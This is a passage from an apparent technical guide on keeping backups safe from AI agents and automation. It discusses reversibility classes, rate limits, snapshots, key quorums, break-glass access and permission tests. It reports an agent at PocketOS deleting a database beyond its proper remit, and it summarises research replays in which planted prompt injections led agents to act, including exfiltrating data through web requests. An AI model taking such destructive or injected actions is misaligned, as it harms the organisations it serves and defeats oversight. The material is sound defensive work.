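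The program had also deleted about 161,000 of those files before Google had backed them up, so no retention period could have helped. Google got most of these files back because they were shop-bought or promotional tracks and the shop still had the originals.

Responding to an incident can take longer than detecting it. On 5 April 2022, a mistaken deletion cut off 775 customers of the software company Atlassian from its products. Atlassian restored the first customers on 8 April and the last by 18 April. None lost more than five minutes of data, but a team in that position with backups that expired after a week would have lost some of those backups before it finished restoring. Such a team should first extend the retention of every copy it may need, which takes minutes, and only then start restoring.

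In its review of the outage, Atlassian (2022) promised soft deletes across all its systems. It said that deletions like the one that caused the outage should be prohibited or have several layers of protection, including a staged rollout and a tested plan for reversing them. By November, Atlassian had reduced the number of services that could delete anything and was preparing to delay the deletion of whole customer sites. These changes amount to forbidding, delaying and limiting the same action, which is sensible when a single mistake can affect hundreds of customers.

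### Limits on how much can go at once

A delay gives people time before a deletion becomes final. A rate limit restricts how much an actor can delete in the meantime:

largest loss = rate limit × (detection time + response time)

Suppose a shop has a million customer records and its database refuses to delete more than 500 an hour. An agent that deletes records for 67 hours from Friday evening can remove 33,500, or about 3.4%. Without the limit, it could remove all of them in seconds. With the limit, the shop would still need a backup to restore the deleted records, but it could stay open while restoring them.

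Rate limits work poorly when there are only a few valuable items. A firm with five backups gains nothing from a cap of five deletions a day, just as AWS's limit on closing accounts does not protect a small organisation. A minimum number of retained copies works better, such as a rule that the storage service always keeps the newest ten. A rate limit also has to count the data deleted rather than the commands, because one command can drop a table of a million rows. It has to cover all principals together, since ten agents with a limit of 500 deletions an hour each can delete 5,000 items an hour.

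Google reports that engineers are often reluctant to set alarms on deletion rates because individual users' rates vary widely. It suggests monitoring the total across all users and setting the alarm at an extreme level, such as ten times the 95th percentile (the rate that the system stays below 95% of the time). If the 95th percentile is 2,000 deletions a day, the alarm goes off at 20,000. A fault that deletes 15,000 records a day would not trigger it and could remove 900,000 in two months, so regular checks of the data itself are also needed to catch slower losses.

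Ordinary automation needs these limits as much as agents do. Late on 19 October 2025, a clean-up program at AWS deleted an old set of internet address records that another program had just put back into use. This immediately removed every address in AWS's northern Virginia region for DynamoDB, a database service that many others depend on. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, engineers identified the source after 50 minutes and had restored all the records by 2:25 the next morning, more than two and a half hours after the deletion. The system had checked the age of the records before applying them, but an unusual delay meant that the check was out of date by the time it applied them. A fixed rule against deleting the set in use would have prevented the deletion.

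The same outage later caused automated health checks to fail on working machines, so AWS's load balancers, which spread traffic across servers, took healthy capacity out of service. AWS responded with what it calls velocity control, a limit on how much capacity one load balancer can remove when health checks fail. The table's cap on server restarts has the same purpose. Although a single restart is harmless, restarting every server at once can do as much damage as the fault that prompted it.

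### Five classes of reversibility

A person can sort ten actions by hand, but an agent may have hundreds of tools. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) proposes a common vocabulary for describing whether someone can undo an action, and suggests a policy for each of its Reversibility Classes.

| Class | Meaning | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | The call changes nothing outside the agent | Act freely |
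| R1, restorable | The agent can put back the exact earlier state | Act, then tell somebody |
| R2, compensable | A known further step reaches an acceptable result at a limited cost | Ask, or stay within a budget approved in advance |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Nobody can recall the effect or make up for it | Never act alone |

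R1 requires that a complete record of the earlier state exists, that the principal already has the authority to restore it, and that no outsider has seen or acted on the changed state. Deliberately sending content to outsiders is therefore R4, even if the sender can delete the message afterwards. R3 also includes changes to access, credentials and the availability of a service.

The class depends on the principal's own authority, so the same deletion can have different classes for different people. When PocketOS lost its database, only Railway's staff could reach the useful copies, so the deletion would probably have been R3 for PocketOS. With a 48-hour undo, it would have been much closer to R1 for two days and R3 or R4 after that. The scheme has an optional field for such undo windows.

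A program assigns each call a class from a registry of tools. If a call has several effects, the worst one determines its class, and a call to a tool that isn't in the registry gets R4. A call's arguments can lower its class only if they match a narrowly defined safe form. A database query that begins with SELECT, the usual command for reading, is not automatically R0, because it can call a function that changes data.

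The registry covers 536 tools on 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting agents to tools. It puts 333 tools in R0, 31 in R1, 18 in R2, 39 in R3 and 115 in R4. More than half of the tools that change anything are in R4, the irreversible class. These labels are drafts, and the counts don't measure how often agents use the tools.

MCP has its own labels, which a tool's maker can use to mark it as read-only or destructive. Waghmare and Sufi were able to compare these labels with the registry for 481 tools and found 118 differences. For 61 tools, the difference would change whether the agent has to ask for approval, with MCP's labels letting 20 through where the registry requires approval and stopping 41 where it doesn't. Some of these differences are unavoidable, because a yes-or-no label for "destructive" can't express that an action is reversible at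 a known price.

The registry's labels are also uncertain. Sufi reviewed 150 of them with an AI model's help and rated 148. The ratings matched the registry in 75 cases, were higher in 67 and lower in 6. The disagreement was greatest for R1, where Sufi kept only one of 31 tools in the class and moved the rest up. This was not an independent check, since Sufi is a co-author and approved most of the model's suggestions in batches. Still, the results suggest that people should be slow to believe that an action is exactly restorable.

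### Replaying recorded runs

Waghmare and Sufi then tested the classes on 2,158 runs that two earlier projects had recorded, all with the model Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In 949 of the runs, somebody had planted a malicious instruction for the agent to find. The other 1,209 were ordinary tasks, such as changing a flight or handling a shop order. The researchers went through the recorded calls, without rerunning the agents, and counted the points where each policy would have required the agent to stop and ask a person.

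The attack had succeeded in 47 of the 949 runs, and in 29 of these the researchers could tell which action carried it out.

| Policy | Approval requests in 1,209 ordinary runs | Attack actions held for approval, out of 29 |
|---|---|---|
| Ask only before high-severity actions | 1,087 | 9 |
| Ask before anything that writes | 1,895 | 18 |
| Reversibility Classes with a session guard | 1,904 | 29 |

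The session guard tracks what an agent has already done. Once the agent has read any data, the guard treats every tool that could send data outside as R4, unless the destination is on an approved list. The guard held all 29 attack actions and added nine approval requests, an increase of about 0.5%.

All 11 additional catches depend on treating a web page fetch as a possible way for data to leave, since an attacker can hide stolen text in the page's address. They all come from one simulated workplace, modelled on the chat service Slack. When the researchers treated web visits as ordinary reading, the guard caught 18, the same as the simpler policy. The result is therefore good evidence for watching web requests, but rather weak evidence for the five classes.

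The researchers expected the guard to need fewer approvals than the simpler policy, but it did not. They also state that 29 out of 29 is not a general rate of preventing attacks. The replay covers one model, the researchers judged which actions counted, and nobody knows what the agents or approvers would have done after a pause. They do not claim that the labels are accurate across the registry or that using the scheme reduces harm in practice. The program passed all 738 checks, but these were derived from its own rules, so they show only that it follows those rules.

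A further gap for an organisation's last line of recovery is that the replay didn't test attempts to destroy backups. The classes also cover only one of the four conditions for a fixed control. Deleting a scratch file that has no copy is irreversible but harmless, while showing customers the wrong prices for an hour may be easy to correct but very expensive. Waghmare and Sufi accept this and say that reversibility should not replace a judgement of severity.

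### Taking a copy before every destructive action

Another approach is to make more actions reversible, so that fewer need approval. *PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) describes a design in which the model that plans cannot act. It sends each proposed action to a separate program, which checks it and carries it out. Before that program overwrites or deletes a file or changes a setting, it saves a complete snapshot of whatever the action will affect. A user who later discovers a mistake can return to the snapshot with one command.

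In Waghmare and Sufi's terms, the snapshot moves an action to R1. Their scheme allows this only if the system confirms before the call that it has saved the copy. If saving fails, the action goes back to its original class. In a version of their replay with such copies, 15 of 59 additions to files qualified, which removed 15 approval requests. Fourteen of those requests were in runs with a planted instruction, so the agent would have made nearly all of the changes without asking while under attack. This is a little uncomfortable, although the simulated restores did bring back every file exactly.

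A snapshot, like any other copy, has to be kept until the damage has been detected and dealt with. Fokou's program limits snapshots by number (100 by default) and by age (30 days). The agent can't alter the snapshots directly, which is a strength, and 30 days is a reasonable period. But if the program deletes the oldest snapshot whenever it reaches 100, an agent that overwrites 101 files in a minute will cause the first snapshot to be deleted. Clean-up jobs that keep a fixed number of backups have the same weakness.

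Snapshots also can't restore anything outside the system that takes them. Fokou says they can't reverse a sent email or a request to another company's service, and recommends human approval for such actions. The deletion at PocketOS was such a request, so a local snapshot would not have contained the database.

Fokou measured how well the design blocks harmful actions but reported no results for rolling them back. With its default settings, the design stopped 277 of 280 attacks and none of 50 legitimate actions. With the strictest settings, it stopped all 280 attacks but also 18 of the legitimate actions (36%). Fokou adjusted the rules after early tests exposed gaps, so the block rate may well be lower against unfamiliar attacks. Applying the strictest settings to everything is risky, because people will want to turn off a safety system that blocks a third of their ordinary work.

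### Who decides, and when

In the Five Eyes guidance, the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partner agencies advise organisations to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains" until security practices, tests and standards mature. This advice seems meant for a period when the technology is immature. The case for fixed controls around backups is more lasting, because a thief can steal the credential of even a perfectly reliable agent.

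The agencies ask organisations to classify agents' actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, and to require human approval before high-impact ones. Likelihood is the hardest of these to judge, for the same reason that w is hard to find. It is easier to establish how fast an action is and how often it is legitimately needed, and including these would make the guidance more practical.

Several of its recommendations match the table of ten actions. The agencies want a human checkpoint before system resets and before data leaves the network, and they would quarantine any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it. They are stricter than the table on permissions, since they would prohibit agents from changing their own privileges. They also recommend rate limits that interrupt long-running tasks, and settings that make an agent stop and refer to a person when it is uncertain.

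That last recommendation depends on the agent recognising its uncertainty, which the agent at PocketOS did not do. The agencies' rule that designers or operators decide when an action needs approval avoids this weakness, because those people can decide in advance and with a full inventory.

Using a second model to judge whether a call is reversible helps only in part. *POLAR* (2026) includes, for comparison, a model that is given a tool's name and arguments and must answer "reversible" or "irreversible". Such a model could probably identify volumeDelete as dangerous from its name, but the request would not show whether the disk held a company's only copy of its bookings. *POLAR*'s own method searches for steps that would reverse a call and scores them by fixed rules. A true inverse scores highest, a step that only compensates scores less, and an effect outside the system scores zero. The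 same call in the same circumstances therefore always gets the same answer, and people can inspect the rules beforehand.

Operators can also decide before a task begins whether an agent may do it unattended. *Revisable by Design* (2026) defines a reversibility ratio between 0 and 1 for a whole task, which depends on the task's tools and is known before the agent starts. An operator could let an agent work unattended overnight on a task with a high ratio, and keep a task with a low ratio for office hours.

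Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 public papers and documents, and found that only 6 made clear where an agent stops for approval and only 2 made clear the means of recovery. They argue for putting these checkpoints before consequential changes that are hard to reverse, because asking for approval of every change leads to approval fatigue, and a checkpoint after the change comes too late. A customer who can't find out where an agent stops should assume that it doesn't, and use the storage service to limit what the agent can do.

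### Do fixed controls give up the gains of automation?

An agent is valuable because it can finish in minutes what would take a person days. If it has to wait for a person, the organisation pays for the agent and still works at human speed. This is a serious objection to the controls, and it is stronger the more actions they stop.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 calls that agents made to tools through its service, and judged only 0.8% of them to be irreversible. At that rate, an agent making 1,000 calls would stop eight times if every irreversible call needed a person's approval. At ten minutes per approval, that would take 80 minutes of the person's time. Many of those eight calls would not threaten anything important, so the agent would stop less often if the rule covered only irreversible calls that are rarely needed and could cause severe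 loss.

The figure is very different in Waghmare and Sufi's replay, where the guard would have required approval for 1,904 of 8,761 calls in ordinary runs, or about 217 in every 1,000. At ten minutes each, those 217 approvals would take about 36 hours. Part of the difference comes from the tasks, since customer service agents spend much of their time changing orders and bookings. The rest probably comes from the threshold, because the guard also requires approval for actions that can be reversed at a modest cost. The objection is therefore strong against requiring approval for everything above R1, but much weaker against a short list of fixed controls.

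A Claude model assigned the labels behind Anthropic's figure, and it judged each call separately, so a harmful series of harmless-looking calls would not count. The data come from one provider in late 2025 and early 2026, and nearly half the calls were for software engineering. The figure could be higher for agents that run infrastructure, and it may have grown as organisations have given agents more to do. An organisation can find its own figure by counting calls in its logs before it switches on any control.

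A delay holds up work less than an approval does because the agent doesn't have to wait. With a soft delete, the disk looks to the agent as if it is gone at once, so the task continues, and the organisation pays for a few more days of storage. For actions that are frequent and only moderately risky, a budget can replace individual approvals, as the suggested policy for R2 allows. A person might agree once that an agent may delete up to 20 test disks a day, and the agent would stop only at the twenty-first. The replay assumed no such budgets, so its count of 1,904 requests is too high for a company that uses them.

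Some controls may even make people faster. Gmail runs programs that check its stored data daily, and Google reports that they catch inconsistencies within 24 hours. Google credits these checks, along with other good practices, with giving engineers the confidence to change the storage system more than once a week. It admits that building such checks slows a team down at first, and that Gmail's checks use a significant part of the service's computing power. Google offers no comparison with a team that lacked them, so this is informed opinion from people who have run a very large system. One reason to believe it is that a team that finds damage within a day can keep its delays short and let an agent change far more without asking.

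## What do hard limits cost, and what happens in an emergency?

A rule that stops one person from destroying backups can also stop an organisation from restoring them. In 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), an academic society for encryption researchers, could not decrypt the votes in its own election. Three trustees each held part of the key, and decryption needed all three parts so that no two trustees could collude to read votes or decide the outcome. One trustee permanently lost their part. As Schneier reported in *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* (2025), the society had to void the election and arrange another, in which any two of the three trustees could decrypt the result.

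According to heise's *WTF*, a German news report, the society had apparently considered collusion a much greater risk than locking itself out. The original rule failed the single-actor test because any one trustee could destroy the result, on purpose or by accident. The new rule passes, but it lets two trustees collude.

### Keeping a task possible when people are missing

Li, Tripunitara and Wang, in *Resiliency Policies in Access Control*, studied how an organisation can keep a task possible when some of its staff are absent, a question they took up after Hurricane Katrina. Earlier research on access control had mostly asked how to keep people out. Their resiliency policy, written rp⟨P, s, d, t⟩, has four parts:

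- P is the set of permissions that the task needs.
- s is the number of absences that the organisation must be able to tolerate.
- d is the number of separate teams that must still be able to do the task.
- t is the largest size a team may have.

A system satisfies the policy if, no matter which s users are absent, the remaining users can still form d teams that share no members. Each team must have at most t people, who together hold every permission in P.

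Checking this can take a very long time in general, but restoring a backup usually needs only one team, which can be any size. In that case, it is enough to count the people who hold each permission and check that the smallest count is greater than s. Suppose a restore requires signing in to the backup account, which four people can do, decrypting the data, which two can do, and creating new servers, which five can do. The company can tolerate only one absence, because if two people are away, they might be the two who can decrypt. Training a sixth person to create servers would not change this.

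Resiliency and separation of duties are useful only together, because a company could satisfy any resiliency policy by giving everyone every permission, and any separation of duties by giving nobody any. Li and colleagues combine them into one policy, under which a task needs at least k people and stays possible when any s are absent. In their smallest example, releasing money takes three permissions: endorsing the request, issuing the cheque and logging the payment. Of the three employees, Alice can endorse and issue, Bob can endorse and log, and Carl can issue and log. Nobody can release money alone, but any two of them can, so the office meets the policy for k = 2 and s = 1.

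The combined policy needs at least k + s people, because the task requires k people and that many must still be available when s are absent. A company that wants to require three people and cover two absences therefore needs at least five.

Five people may not be enough if the task divides into only a few permissions. With three permissions and k = 3, nobody may hold more than one, and each needs three holders to survive two absences, so the company needs nine people. Li and colleagues show that five people are enough if there are at least ten permissions. With ten, the company gives each permission to a different group of three people. Any two people lack the permission held by the other three, but any three have all ten between them. Using ten separate permissions for a restore would be impractical, but splitting one key into five shares has the same effect.

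Small organisations could also lend permissions temporarily. In another of the paper's examples, a task needs two permissions that no one person may hold together, and the company wants to tolerate one absence. Fixed permissions would require four people. Three are enough if Alice and Bob hold one permission each and Carl, who normally has neither, receives Alice's or Bob's while that person is away. This is a sensible way to cover a restore, but it is riskier for deletion because anyone who can record Alice as absent can give Carl her permission.

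### Five keyholders

Suppose five people guard a company's backups, and any three of them must agree before the company can restore or delete a copy. Deleting a backup then takes three people, and the company can still restore one after losing any two of the five. The table compares this with other quorums. Its last column assumes that each person is out of reach 10% of the time, independently of the others.

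| Quorum | People needed to approve a deletion | Keyholders the company can lose and still restore | Chance that too few are available for a restore |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 2 | 3 | 0.05% |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 2 | 0.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 4 | 1 | 8% |
| 5 of 5 | 5 | 0 | 41% |

The real chances are probably worse, since a flood, a strike or a company outing can make several people unavailable at once. Even without such events, requiring four of five people looks like a poor rule for restoring, as it would fail about one time in twelve.

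The company can set different quorums for deleting backups and restoring them. If the keyholders wrongly refuse a deletion, the company pays for storage it doesn't need, but wrongly approving one can destroy the last copy. If too few keyholders answer a request to restore, the company may stay closed for days, while wrongly approving a restore lets somebody read data they shouldn't. For most companies, this suggests a low quorum for restoring, perhaps two of five, and either a high quorum for deleting, perhaps four of five, or a compliance lock that permits no early deletion. A hospital or a law firm, for which a leak could be as bad as a loss, might prefer three of five for restoring.

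The quorum for deleting a backup and the quorum for reading it need separate mechanisms. The storage service can count approvals for a deletion, while a split encryption key controls who can read the backup. But keyholders can also make the backup unreadable by destroying their shares of the key. If decryption needs m of n shares, this takes n − m + 1 people. When decryption needs two of five shares, four people would have to destroy theirs, but when it needs four of five, any two people could do it. Raising the decryption quorum therefore makes spying harder but sabotage easier. The IACR's first election was the extreme case because it needed all three shares, so one lost share was enough to prevent decryption.

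### How to split a key

In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a method for splitting a key into n shares so that any m of them can rebuild it. To require three of five shares, a program sets a in the curve y = a + bx + cx² to the value of the key, picks b and c at random, and gives each keyholder a different point on the curve. It takes three points to determine such a curve, so any three keyholders can work out a together, but two cannot.

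Suppose the key is 7, b = 4 and c = 1, and each share is the remainder when 7 + 4x + x² is divided by 17. At x = 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the shares are 12, 2, 11, 5 and 1. The first three keyholders recover the key by calculating 3 × 12 − 3 × 2 + 11 = 41, which leaves a remainder of 7 when divided by 17. Two keyholders alone learn nothing about the key, because all 17 possible keys fit their two points equally well. Real keys work the same way with much larger numbers, and a quorum of two uses a straight line instead of a curve.

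Combining the shares recreates the whole key, so the keyholders should do this on an offline computer that none of them controls alone. Shares keep working after their holders leave the company. Splitting the same key again doesn't cancel the old shares, so three former employees could still combine theirs. The company therefore has to encrypt new backups with a new key and wait for the old backups to expire.

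### Emergency access that cannot delete

Gathering a quorum may take too long in an emergency. Many organisations therefore keep break-glass access, which is normally sealed and raises an alarm when used. A thief can also claim an emergency, so the safest design limits what anyone can do with this access.

| Purpose | What the access allows | People needed | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|
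| Restore | Copying a backup into a new, empty account | Two, to rebuild the key | Overwriting live data or the stored copy |
| Stop | Suspending agents, software releases and clean-up jobs, and disabling their credentials | One | Stopping new backups or disabling the keyholders' own access |
| Isolate | Cutting the network between production and the protected tier | One | Keeping it cut for more than a day without a second person |
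| Delete | Nothing | Not available | Stored copies, retention periods, keys and accounts |

The access must also exclude changes to access rules, or its user could grant themselves everything in the last column. Isolation needs a time limit because an isolated tier receives no new backups, while the locks on its old ones get closer to expiring. A false alarm could still close the business for a few hours, but staff can reverse the closure.

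NIST advises caution about requiring two approvals when public or environmental safety depends on an immediate response. Under its stricter control on audit records, organisations do not require dual authorization at all in those circumstances. If an agent at a waterworks starts adding the wrong dose of chemicals, for example, an operator has to be able to stop it without first finding a colleague, and the "stop" row allows this. Deleting a backup is hardly ever that urgent, so the last row can stay as it is.

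NIST also describes an audited override of access controls for events such as a threat to human life or to an organisation's critical work. Only roles the organisation has chosen may use it, under conditions set in advance. Under a separate control, the system automatically removes or disables emergency accounts after a set period. Both controls suit break-glass access. But if the override could also lift the locks on backups, any person or agent allowed to use it could destroy the backups alone.

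Emergency access also has to work when normal systems have failed. On 4 October 2021, a maintenance command disconnected Facebook's data centres around the world after a bug kept an auditing tool from blocking it. According to Facebook (2021), engineers lost their normal remote access, their separate backup network, and many of the internal tools they would have used to investigate. The company sent people to the data centres, where they were delayed further by strict physical security and equipment designed to be hard to modify.

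Facebook still considered the trade worthwhile, because the hardening improves security every day and slows recovery only in a rare event. It didn't say how much longer recovery took, so outsiders can't check this judgement. The case seems stronger still for backups, because a slow restore is expensive but the loss of the last copy is permanent. An organisation can also shorten the delay cheaply by keeping the break-glass credentials, instructions and keyholders' phone numbers on paper, away from the systems they would be used to restore.

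### Paying for a mistake that nobody can delete

A compliance lock protects data locked by mistake as firmly as it protects good backups. AWS's long-standing list price for standard S3 storage in northern Virginia is $0.023 per gigabyte per month. At that rate, one 2-terabyte copy costs $46 a month, or $552 if the company locks it for a year, which is a small sum for the last copy of a business's records. But if a faulty script locks 50 terabytes of temporary files, the bill is $1,150 a month. A 30-day lock would limit the total cost to about that amount, while a seven-year lock would bring it to $96,600.

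Longer locks also make ordinary backups cost more. A company that makes a full 2-terabyte copy every night and locks each one for a year will eventually store 365 copies, at $16,790 a month. If it instead locked every copy for 30 days and then extended the lock on one copy a month to a year, it would store about 41 copies and pay around $1,890 a month. Backup programs that store only changes would reduce both figures.

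Starting with a short lock also gives staff a month to notice a mistake before they extend the lock. But an intruder or a fault could stop the extensions. The company would still have its most recent month of backups, but the older ones would expire. A missed extension should therefore raise an alarm outside production.

Limiting how much data each system may add per day would reduce the damage further. A single cap for the whole tier would be dangerous, because an intruder could use it up with junk data and block genuine backups. With these precautions, the objection seems manageable for most companies, though a firm with very large, fast-changing files may reasonably lock only part of its data.

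### Personal data that the law says must go

Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right to have an organisation erase their personal data "without undue delay". The right applies on six grounds, for instance when the organisation no longer needs the data, or when the person withdraws the consent that was its only legal basis for using the data. It has five exceptions, including for data that the organisation must keep by law or needs for legal claims. A shop may therefore have to keep a former customer's invoices but erase their browsing history. If both are in a locked backup, the shop can't erase the browsing history from it.

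Regulators disagree about how serious this is. *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026), from the European Data Protection Board, combines the findings of 32 data protection authorities, which received answers from 764 organisations. The board, which coordinates these authorities, accepts that changing or deleting data inside a backup may be inadvisable, because intact backups protect personal data too. But it expects organisations to track erasure requests and apply them, as far as possible, to any system they restore. Many organisations had no specific procedure for this. The board hasn't settled what "without undue delay" means for backups, though it may consider guidance on the question.

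*Right to erasure*, from Britain's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), allows data to stay in a backup until the organisation overwrites it on an established schedule, as long as the data is "beyond use" in the meantime. The German blog datenschutz notizen lists four conditions for data to count as "beyond use". The organisation must not use the data in any way that affects the person, must give no other organisation access to it, must keep it secure, and must commit to deleting it when possible. A locked copy with a fixed expiry date can meet all four conditions.

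ODO 24's *Data deletion from backups* (2025), by a Polish consultancy, compares the rules in several other countries. The French regulator lets erased data remain in a backup until the backup expires, provided the organisation tells people the date and ensures that a restore won't bring their data back. The Danish regulator expects organisations to delete data from backups wherever technically feasible, and to keep a register of erasure requests where it isn't.

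The strictest view comes from UODO's *Usuwanie danych z kopii zapasowych systemów informatycznych* (2025), an article in the Polish regulator's bulletin. In this view, organisations must also erase data from backups and choose backup systems that allow it. ODO 24 concludes that Polish organisations cannot reconcile this position with immutable backups. That may be too pessimistic, since UODO (2025) warns that not every article in the bulletin is its official position, and the EDPB's later report is less strict. But a Polish company that relies on long locks is taking a legal risk.

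Keeping locks short is the simplest way to reduce the conflict. Jisc's *GDPR* (2017), a post from the British universities' technology body, argues that an organisation needs each backup only for as long as it might take to discover a loss. This fits the rule for retention periods, though slow corruption still calls for longer locks on some data. An organisation can therefore put a long lock on invoices, which it must keep anyway, and a short one on browsing histories. The EDPB praises organisations that keep a table of each type of data, its legal basis and its retention period. Such a table would also show how long each lock should be.

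While a lock lasts, the organisation can handle an erasure request in four steps:

1. Delete the person's data from the live systems.
2. Record the request in a register, using a record number instead of a name.
3. Use the locked copy for nothing except recovery.
4. After any restore, apply the register before reopening the service.

The register of erasure requests needs as much protection as the backups. If it disappears with the live database, a restore will bring back everyone who asked to be erased. Somebody who can write to the register could also add a million false requests, and staff would then delete the records of a million genuine customers after the next restore. The company could recover those records from the locked copy, but only if somebody noticed the damage before the lock expired. Before applying the entries in the register, staff should compare their number with the number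 of requests received.

### A separate key for each person

A company can also make data in a locked backup unreadable without changing the backup. It encrypts each customer's records with a different key and keeps the keys outside the backup. When a customer asks for erasure, the company destroys that customer's key, and the records become unreadable in every copy at once, including copies on tape.

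This makes the key store part of the last line of recovery, so it needs locked copies of its own. But while a locked copy of a customer's key exists, the company hasn't really erased the customer's data. A practical compromise is to lock the data for a year and copies of the keys for 30 days, so that an erasure becomes final after a month. At 32 bytes each, the keys for a million customers take up about 32 megabytes, so a company can easily copy them every hour.

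The compromise works only if someone notices a mass deletion of keys within those 30 days. This should be much easier than noticing corrupted records, because a shop that normally receives ten erasure requests a day has no reason to destroy 10,000 keys. A daily limit on key deletions, with quorum approval for anything above it, would stop most of these attacks. A nightly test could also confirm that a sample of current customers' records still decrypts.

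Separate keys are hard to add to an existing system, and some records, such as messages, belong to two people. Names can also remain in logs and search indexes that the company didn't encrypt with these keys. Regulators may want evidence that no copy of a destroyed key remains. The EDPB found organisations that treated partial masking as deletion, which does not satisfy the GDPR. Destroying a key but forgetting a copy would be little better. For a small firm, a short lock and a register are probably enough.

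### Secret or illegal material in a locked copy

Sometimes a backup captures data that should not be there. If it is a password, the company can change it, and the locked copy becomes harmless. A client's confidential document is harder, because nobody can make it obsolete. The company can restrict access to the backup until it expires, and may have to tell the client. Illegal material, such as images of child abuse, is the hardest case, because possessing it may be an offence in some countries, and restricting access doesn't end possession. The company needs legal advice at once and may need to involve the police.

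One precaution is to hold each new copy in ordinary storage for a day, scan it, and only then lock it. The newest copy can be deleted during that day, so the company could lose one more day of records in a successful attack. Scanning also misses things, particularly in files that users have encrypted themselves.

A stronger remedy is to encrypt each backup with its own key and let any four of the five keyholders destroy that key early. This weakens the lock by making an exception to the ban on deleting a key that a backup still needs. Four deceived keyholders, or a thief with four of their credentials, could destroy the key to a good backup. The company can limit the danger by allowing only one backup per request, imposing a week's delay and always excluding the newest ten copies. If the material is in those ten as well, the keyholders would have to wait for newer copies to replace them,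 which may take longer than the law allows.

A company that backs up only its own business records probably doesn't need this exception, but a service that stores files uploaded by strangers has a much stronger reason to want it. Such a service should at least keep those uploads and its own records in separate protected accounts. Then, if it has to close the uploads account to get rid of illegal files, it will still have its customer list, invoices and keys.

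## How can an organisation show that the boundary holds and the copies restore?

Alexey Grigorev was wrong about which backups would survive a deletion, and an organisation can make the same mistake about its own locks, keys and quorums. Rereading the settings may not reveal the mistake, so the organisation has to work out who can reach each copy, try to destroy a disposable one, and restore a real one somewhere safe. It needs all three tests because they catch different faults. For example, a backup may be fully protected from deletion but impossible to load, or it may load within an hour but still be deletable with a single command.

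### Mapping who can reach what

An access map shows what each principal can gain access to, directly or indirectly. It is easiest to draw as a graph, in which an arrow from A to B means that whoever controls A can get control of B. For example, a chain might run from the deployment agent to its server, then to a token in a settings file, the backup operator's role and the daily backup. A principal fails the single-actor test if, for every copy, some chain gives that principal a way to destroy it.

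Jarmak advises following network paths and mounted filesystems as well as tokens and roles, because a list of the tools named in an agent's prompt would miss any authority the agent gets from its environment. It also helps to work backwards from each copy, asking who or what could destroy it by any route, and then who or what could gain control of those people or programs. This may reveal a principal that nobody had listed, such as an old monitoring program or a former contractor's token.

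The map goes out of date whenever permissions change. Jarmak recommends testing again after any change to a role, a scope, a delegation path or a tool's interface, and notes that these can change while a system is running. The provider makes some changes that nobody in the organisation requested. A program should therefore redraw the map every night and before each planned change, and report any new arrows to somebody outside the production team. In the earlier example of three principals, the backup operator's grant to the agent would have appeared as one new arrow.

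This map would be very useful to a thief, so the program that draws it should store it where production systems can't read it. The program needs permission to read everyone's access but not to change anything.

The map can also be wrong, because it records what people believe each credential can do. PocketOS would probably have listed its token as one for managing web domains. Trying to delete something with the token would have shown that the entry was wrong.

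### Testing what the systems refuse

Jarmak tests whether permissions block prohibited actions and allow approved ones. An agent's ordinary identity attempts a prohibited write, and the system that enforces the rule must deny it. An escalated identity, which has temporary permission for one task, must then succeed at that task and fail at related destructive ones. The configuration must pass all three checks, because the first doesn't test whether permitted work can go ahead and the second doesn't test what else the escalated identity can do.

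For an online shop with a protected tier, the same rule might give the following tests, all run against disposable copies and services.

| Credential | Attempt | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's everyday credential | Read the backup status and the age of the newest copy | Succeeds |
| Agent's everyday credential | Permanently delete a locked copy | Refused |
| Agent's everyday credential | Shorten the lock or use an option that bypasses it | Refused |
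| Agent's everyday credential | Take on the backup operator's role or schedule a key for deletion | Refused |
| Agent's temporary credential for one rollback | Return the named test service to its old version | Succeeds |
| Agent's temporary credential for one rollback | Change another service or delete the named one | Refused |
| Backup program's credential | Add a new copy | Succeeds |
| Backup program's credential | Overwrite or delete an existing copy | Refused |
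| Backup administrator's credential | Delete a locked copy or shorten its lock | Refused |

The agent needs the access listed in the first row. Jarmak cites one organisation's report that agents with too little visibility reasoned from incomplete information. He suggests giving agents a read-only display of the latest snapshot's time and the results of restore tests.

The team should test with the agent's real credentials, from the machine where the agent runs, because a test account meant to have the same permissions may differ in the one being tested. A script, rather than the agent, should send the requests, because the agent might decline to delete a backup even if its permissions allow it.

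Each disposable copy should sit beside the real ones, with the same kind of lock, set to expire after only a day or two. If the boundary fails, the team loses only a test file. But the test file might have a stronger lock than the real backups, so the script should also check the lock mode and expiry date of every real copy against the policy.

A deletion request can also fail because of a mistyped name, an expired token or a broken network connection, and a hurried tester might count the error as a pass. To catch this, the team can send the same request for an unlocked disposable copy, using a credential that is allowed to delete it. If that request fails too, the test is faulty.

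An apparent success can also mislead, because Amazon S3 returns "200 OK" for an ordinary delete request while keeping the locked version. The script has to specify the version to delete and then check whether that version still exists. In their experiments on agents' memory files, Chen and colleagues likewise judged each control by what had happened to the file afterwards, not by whether the control had installed correctly.

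Some attempts are too dangerous to carry out for real. A team can test account closure on an empty account in the same organisation, but it can only rely on the map for the provider's own staff and automation.

Published tests of agents offer little help here. *Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 50 papers on the security of agent systems and their engineering foundations. It found that benchmarks mostly measure whether attacks succeed and how far they disrupt the agent's task, and less often measure excessive privileges, the withdrawal of permissions or recovery. An organisation therefore has to write most of these tests itself. It should save the role definitions and lock settings with each result, because a pass applies only to the configuration that produced it.

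### Restoring into an isolated environment

A restore drill should take place in an empty account or network that holds no production credentials and has no route to production. Restored software tends to resume where it left off, so it may email customers, charge cards or run last night's clean-up job against whichever systems its settings point to. Isolation prevents this and also exposes hidden dependencies. If the restore stops because it needs a password from the production account, the team has found a fault that would have stopped a real recovery.

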